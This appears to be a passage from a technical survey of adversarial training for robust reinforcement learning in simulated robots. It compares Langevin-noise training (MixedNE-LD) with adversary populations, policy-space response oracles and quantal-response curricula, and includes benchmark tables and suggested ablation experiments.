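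A fuller experiment would train eight versions, one for each combination of including or omitting the adversary, Langevin noise and the inner loop. All eight should have the same amount of experience and the same total number of actor and critic updates, so the versions without an inner loop would make more rounds of updates per time step. Each version would be tuned over the same number of settings, and the reported results would come from new random seeds.

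If noise improves robustness equally with and without an adversary, the equilibrium is probably not the reason. If noise helps much more with an adversary, the interaction between the players matters, but the noise might be helping them escape bad stationary points rather than approximate a mixed equilibrium. Training new adversaries against the finished policies would help distinguish these explanations, because a closer approximation to the equilibrium should also make the policies less exploitable.

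To test whether the noise helps through exploration, a researcher could record the experience of a robot that trains with Langevin noise, then train one noisy and one noiseless learner on that record. If both do equally well, and better than a noiseless learner that collects its own experience, the noise helped by producing better data. If the noisy learner still does better, the noise helps at least partly through the updates. Tessler and colleagues used a similar separation when they removed their adversary from data collection but kept it in the updates.

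The role of flatness could be tested by comparing the Langevin policies with policies from sharpness-aware training without Langevin noise. If the two sets of policies are equally flat and perform equally well when the mass changes, random sampling is unnecessary for this robustness. If the Langevin policies are more robust but no flatter, flatness does not explain the difference. All these comparisons would also need to include the reward at normal mass, to separate better learning from greater robustness.

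## How does gradient noise compare with other ways of training against varied adversaries?

Researchers have at least three other ways to give a protagonist varied opposition: train several adversaries at once, collect a growing set of policies and calculate how often to use each, or start with one adversary that acts almost at random and gradually make it more purposeful. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) and a study by Wu and colleagues both tested MixedNE-LD. In both, policies trained with MixedNE-LD did worse against newly trained adversaries than policies trained with plain RARL. However, the MixedNE-LD adversary acted on the robot differently from the RARL adversary, so the noise may not be the cause.

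| Method | Adversaries in training | Finished protagonist | What the theory covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNE-LD | one network with noisy updates | one network | an ideal version with whole distributions |
| Adversary population | several networks, equally likely | one network | no convergence proof |
| Response oracles | a growing set with calculated weights | a mixture of stored networks | finite games with nearly exact best replies |
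| Rationality curriculum | one network whose actions become less random | one network | what the equilibrium looks like, not whether training reaches it |

### Several adversaries at once

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push against it and may become unstable when the wind stops. An adversary that draws a new gust at every step is little better, because the gusts cancel out on average. The robot learns to walk carefully only if it expects a steady wind that could come from either side.

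Their method trains one protagonist with n adversaries, which all start from different random weights. Before each episode, the algorithm picks one adversary, with equal probability for each. The protagonist learns from every episode and each adversary only from its own. The objective is

max over θ of min over ω₁, …, ωₙ of (1/n)[J(θ, ω₁) + … + J(θ, ωₙ)].

For a fixed θ, all the adversaries have the same best replies, so this max-min is the same as with a single adversary. But the number of adversaries changes where training can settle. In the game with reward −u² from the second section, the protagonist and a single adversary keep changing their actions in response to each other and never settle. With two adversaries, training can settle where one plays +1, the other plays −1, and the protagonist plays 0, which loses at most 0.01. With three, at least two must play on the same side. If the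 protagonist replies to two at +1 and one at −1, it plays −1/27 and can lose 0.018, less than half of the 0.04 it can lose after training against one.

Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting weights and random gradient estimates to make the adversaries differ. Nothing in the objective keeps them different, so two adversaries that become similar may stay similar.

The experiments tested the method on three simulated robots. In this variant of the noisy-action game, the robot executes the protagonist's full action plus an adversary's action of up to a quarter of that size. The table shows the average reward over ten training runs in eight test conditions, which set the friction of individual body parts to extreme values. The last column is for domain randomisation, where a designer picks a range of masses and frictions and the protagonist trains on random values from it.

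| Robot | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The population helped a lot on the hopper, moderately on the half-cheetah and hardly at all on the ant. Domain randomisation did best on two robots but failed on the half-cheetah, where the policy learned to do well at low friction but did poorly over the rest of the range.

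Vinitsky and colleagues also paired finished hopper policies with adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained with one adversary did well against it but very badly against the others, while policies trained with three adversaries held up against all of them. This is direct evidence that a protagonist can overfit to one adversary, although an adversary trained against the finished policy would be a harder test.

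Adding adversaries does not make training take longer, because the total amount of experience stays the same and the computer can process the networks together. But each adversary gets a smaller share of the experience. On the hopper, the test reward rose with the number of adversaries up to three, then roughly declined. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theory of why populations help. They suggest that the population may approximate a mixed equilibrium, or may make it more likely that at least one adversary is strong. They cite Kamalaruban and colleagues but did not test MixedNE-LD.

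### Policy-space response oracles

A population of equally weighted adversaries cannot represent an equilibrium in which one adversary appears 90 per cent of the time, unless it contains many near-copies of that adversary. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) calculate the weights instead. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) proposed the method for games in general. For a protagonist and an adversary, it works as follows.

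1. Start with a small set of policies for each player. Play every protagonist policy against every adversary policy and record the average returns in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game, like matching pennies, and calculate a mixed equilibrium for it.
3. Train a new protagonist by ordinary reinforcement learning against the adversary's mixture, drawing one stored adversary for each episode. Train a new adversary against the protagonist's mixture in the same way.
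4. Add both new policies to the sets and play the missing pairs to complete the table.
5. Repeat from step 2 until neither new policy does noticeably better than the current mixture.

In the squared-reward game, suppose the protagonist's set starts with +1 and the adversary's with 0. The adversary's best reply to +1 is −1, and the protagonist's best reply to −1 is also −1. If the protagonist then switches entirely to −1, the adversary adds +1. The table now has two protagonist policies and three adversary policies. In any equilibrium of this table, the protagonist plays +1 with a probability between 0.47 and 0.53, which guarantees at least 0.807 in the full game, compared with 0.64 for the best single action. The algorithm returns this mixture, so it avoids the mistake of averaging +1 and −1 into 0.

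Lanctot and colleagues point out that several older methods are the same loop with different weights in step 2. Iterated best response puts all the weight on the latest opponent, and fictitious play weights all earlier opponents equally. RARL and MixedNE-LD are close to iterated best response, because each player learns against the latest version of the other.

If every player has finitely many pure strategies and the new policies are exact best replies, the loop always reaches an equilibrium. It may have to add every strategy first, as in rock-paper-scissors, whose only equilibrium uses all three moves. With neural networks, the replies are approximate, so a round without progress may only mean that reinforcement learning failed to find a better policy.

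The loop also takes a lot of computation. Each new policy may have to relearn basic skills such as walking, and the table grows with the square of the number of policies. Ten policies per player make 100 pairs, and playing each pair for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps takes 10 million steps, twenty times what Kamalaruban and colleagues used for an entire training run. Lanctot and colleagues offer a parallel version that fixes the number of rounds in advance and avoids storing the table. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove the simulated games altogether.

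### Disturbances that change slowly

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, applied PSRO to simulated robots. They object that the usual adversary can push hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next, which real wind rarely does. They limit each disturbance to a size of ε and its change between steps to about ε/5, so the adversary needs about ten steps to go from a full push in one direction to a full push in the opposite direction.

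This limit gives the adversary fewer options, but it often made the learned attacks more damaging. A steady push can topple a robot that withstands pushes in alternating directions, and a smaller set of attacks is easier to search.

For action disturbances, Liang and colleagues compared their method, which uses PSRO, with policies from both of Tessler and colleagues' games. They trained each method ten times, attacked the finished policies with newly trained adversaries, and reported the run with the median result. On the humanoid, their method beat the strongest alternative by 17 per cent against ordinary attacks and by 40 per cent against slowly changing ones. It also did better when random actions replaced some of the policy's own, a disturbance not used in training. They did not include MixedNE-LD in the comparison.

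The results support training against a stored mixture, but the PSRO policies also differed from the others in other ways. They had trained against slowly changing disturbances, while most of the others had not. They also had recurrent networks, whose memory helps when a disturbance persists. They trained for 10 million steps (about 20 hours on one graphics processor) on the three easier robots and 20 million steps (about 40 hours) on the ant and the humanoid. In the paper's tests with falsified sensor readings, the alternating-training baselines trained for only 2 to 10 million steps.

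Liang and colleagues prove convergence to an approximate equilibrium for tasks with a fixed number of steps and finitely many actions. Each round that does not reach such an equilibrium must add a new deterministic policy, and there are only finitely many to add. Even a small problem with ten states and three actions has 59,049 deterministic policies, if the policies depend only on the state. A robot with continuous torques has infinitely many possible policies, so the proof does not cover these experiments.

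### An adversary that starts out random

Reddi and colleagues vary how well a single adversary plays. Their starting point is the quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but still make mistakes. If each player's reward includes a bonus for the entropy of its actions, with temperature β for the protagonist and α for the adversary, the equilibrium policies satisfy

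μ(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/β),
ν(b | s) ∝ exp(−Q(s, b)/α).

In the first line, Q(s, a) is the protagonist's expected return from action a when the adversary follows ν. In the second, Q(s, b) is the protagonist's expected return from following μ when the adversary plays b. Suppose the adversary has two actions, and one lowers the protagonist's return by 1 more than the other. The adversary chooses the more harmful action with probability 0.52 at α = 10, 0.73 at α = 1, and 0.99995 at α = 0.1. As both temperatures approach zero, the probability of a mistake goes to zero and the players approach a Nash equilibrium.

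Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL) lowers the temperature α during training. In each round it draws several temperatures from a gamma distribution and trains first the adversary and then the protagonist at those temperatures. Both networks receive the temperature as an input. The algorithm then moves the distribution towards lower temperatures, but the protagonist's estimated return must stay above a threshold and the distribution must not change too much in one round. On a hopping task, the temperature stayed level or rose again when the protagonist's return fell below the threshold.

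The second limit needs some tuning. If it is too tight, the adversary still makes many mistakes when training ends, and if it is too loose, the adversary improves faster than the protagonist can adapt.

Reddi and colleagues start the average temperature at 0.05 and aim for 0.001. At 0.05, if one action lowers the return by 0.1 more than another, an adversary in equilibrium would choose the more harmful action about seven times as often. The early adversary is therefore close to random only when its actions have very similar effects, although the paper describes it as completely irrational.

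Reddi and colleagues also used the same automatic scheme to raise the adversary's maximum force instead of its rationality. Averaged over 15 tasks, that version was 3.3 per cent less robust to changes in mass, friction and similar properties than SAC without an adversary, while QARL was 48.7 per cent more robust. Starting with a weak adversary is evidently not enough to explain QARL's gain. A weak adversary that always pushes the same way may still prepare the protagonist only for that push, whereas a random one exposes it to many different pushes.

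In another task, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze against a side wind. RARL converged to a poor policy, while QARL learned a gait that anchors one leg to the ground and moves forward with the others. The QARL policy withstood wind forces four times as strong as those in training.

Gradient noise can be combined with a curriculum. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) trains drones with a curriculum and adds Langevin noise to both players' updates.

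### Random actions and random weights

QARL's equilibrium has the same exponential form as the entropy-regularised equilibrium over network weights. The two are identical in the squared-reward game because the action is the only parameter. They differ in tasks with many steps because QARL samples an action at every step, whereas network weights are sampled once per episode.

An adversary that pushes a robot by +1 or −1 at each of 100 steps can choose the direction by coin toss at every step, or only once at the start. If it tosses at every step, the pushes mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 10 in size. If it tosses once, the sum is always 100 in size. Both directions are equally likely in either case, but only training against the second adversary prepares the robot for a steady wind from an unknown side.

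Populations and PSRO can represent the second adversary with two stored networks. QARL varies how consistently its adversary chooses harmful actions, but it doesn't make the adversary push in different directions at different temperatures. A distribution over weights can represent both winds in principle, but MixedNE-LD keeps only one adversary network.

### Changing what the players aim for

Some recent methods change the players' objectives instead of storing more policies. Wu and colleagues do this to stop the adversary from repeatedly knocking the protagonist over. They give the adversary the reward

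−(r + R(s)),

where r is the protagonist's reward and R(s) measures how close the robot is to failure. For the walker, R rises when the torso drops below a height of 1.2, tilts, or moves too fast. The adversary thus loses reward when the robot is in danger, so it has a reason to ease off. The two players' rewards no longer add up to zero. The protagonist's return at an equilibrium of this game is therefore not a guaranteed minimum against an adversary that only wants to do harm.

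Their method, RACER, adds this risk term to QARL and also penalises disagreement between SAC's two critics. Like TD3, SAC uses the lower of the two estimates, so large disagreements make it too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues tried several weights for the penalty on four tasks with changed mass, friction and other properties. On every task, weights of 0.01 and 0.0001 gave higher average rewards than no penalty, but 0.001 gave lower ones. This reversal has no obvious explanation, which suggests that chance differences between training runs affected the results.

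Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, combine quantal responses with risk aversion. Each player prepares for opponents that deviate from their expected behaviour, at a cost that grows with the size of the deviation. One version replaces the average payoff E[u] with

−(1/κ) log E[exp(−κu)],

where κ sets the degree of risk aversion (τ in the paper's notation). If a policy earns 1 against half of its opponents and 0 against the other half, its average payoff is 0.5. The risk-averse value is 0.38 at κ = 1 and 0.07 at κ = 10, approaching the worst case as κ grows. A protagonist can in this way hedge against many opponents without training against each of them.

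The solution also changes smoothly when the estimated payoffs change, while a Nash equilibrium may not. Suppose two actions differ in value by 0.001 and an estimation error reverses their order. An exact best reply switches from one action to the other, while a quantal response at temperature 0.1 changes its probabilities by only half a percentage point. This is useful when a neural network estimates the payoffs.

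Gonzales and colleagues prove that, apart from approximation errors, their algorithm's average shortfall per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K episodes. The proof assumes that there are finitely many actions and that values are linear in known features, so it does not apply to the robots discussed here. In their experiments on coordination games, the policies remained competitive with their training partners and performed better with unfamiliar ones.

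In cooperative games, an adversary that plays as a teammate can lower the shared reward simply by refusing to cooperate, and the protagonist learns nothing from that. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) allows only adversaries whose behaviour would be a best reply to some possible partner. It enforces this rule with extra "manipulator" policies, which steer what the adversary learns. The rule changes nothing in a zero-sum game, because the most harmful adversary is already a best reply to the protagonist. This means the rule cannot solve the knocking-over problem that Wu and colleagues describe.

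Other work assumes a single worst-case opponent. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025) train a sequence model on recorded games and assume that the adversary sees each action before it replies, so randomising actions has no benefit.

### Direct tests of MixedNE-LD

Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with MixedNE-LD and other methods on 15 MuJoCo tasks, with ten training runs each. They built every protagonist on SAC and gave each player about 500,000 steps. The table shows average changes relative to SAC without an adversary. "Performance" is the return against a new adversary trained against the frozen protagonist. "Robustness" is the return without an adversary when the robot's physical properties vary. CAT raises the adversary's strength on a fixed schedule.

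| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Curriculum on force | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

MixedNE-LD came second in robustness, with twice RARL's gain. This agrees with the original finding that its policies tolerate changes in mass and friction. But they did worse than RARL's policies against new adversaries, and that is the more direct test of whether training has approached an equilibrium.

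Wu and colleagues repeated the new-adversary test on four tasks, with five runs per method. The table shows the average return and the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 498 ± 1 |
| MixedNE-LD | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238 ± 180 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301 ± 21 |
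| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498 ± 1 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 499 ± 0 |

MixedNE-LD scores lower than RARL on all four tasks. On three of them, the gap is less than one standard deviation, which is too small to establish with five runs. The gap is clear only on cartpole, a pole-balancing task.

That gap may come from how the adversaries act. In both papers, the adversaries of MixedNE-LD and CAT share the protagonist's controls, while those of the other methods apply their own forces. On cartpole, Wu and colleagues limited these forces to 0.005 to avoid a total collapse, and the three methods that use them scored nearly the maximum of 500. MixedNE-LD's adversary had a 10 per cent share of the executed action, which may be far more disruptive. CAT and MixedNE-LD also have the two lowest scores in every column, which suggests that sharing controls contributes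 to the gap. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the curriculum on force did almost as badly in the first table, and its adversary applied its own forces.

Isolating the effect of the noise would require training agents in the same shared-control game without it, and neither paper includes that comparison. Neither paper explains whether the new adversaries that attacked the finished MixedNE-LD policies also shared the controls. If they did, the methods were tested under different conditions.

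The version of MixedNE-LD in these experiments also differs from the original. It started with a noise level of 0.001 on every task, whereas Kamalaruban and colleagues had tuned the level for each robot. The published settings omit the number of inner steps and the averaging weight. SAC also samples its actions randomly, so the protagonist combines random actions with gradient noise.

Wu and colleagues used the code that Reddi and colleagues released, so the second test is not an independent implementation. They also added RACER's two changes to MixedNE-LD, which raised its returns on the half-cheetah. This suggests that MixedNE-LD's difficulties came partly from the critics and an overly destructive adversary, neither of which Langevin noise addresses. *UACER* also uses MixedNE-LD as a baseline, with five runs per task. None of these papers compares MixedNE-LD with an adversary population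 or PSRO, the two methods that store a mixture of adversaries.
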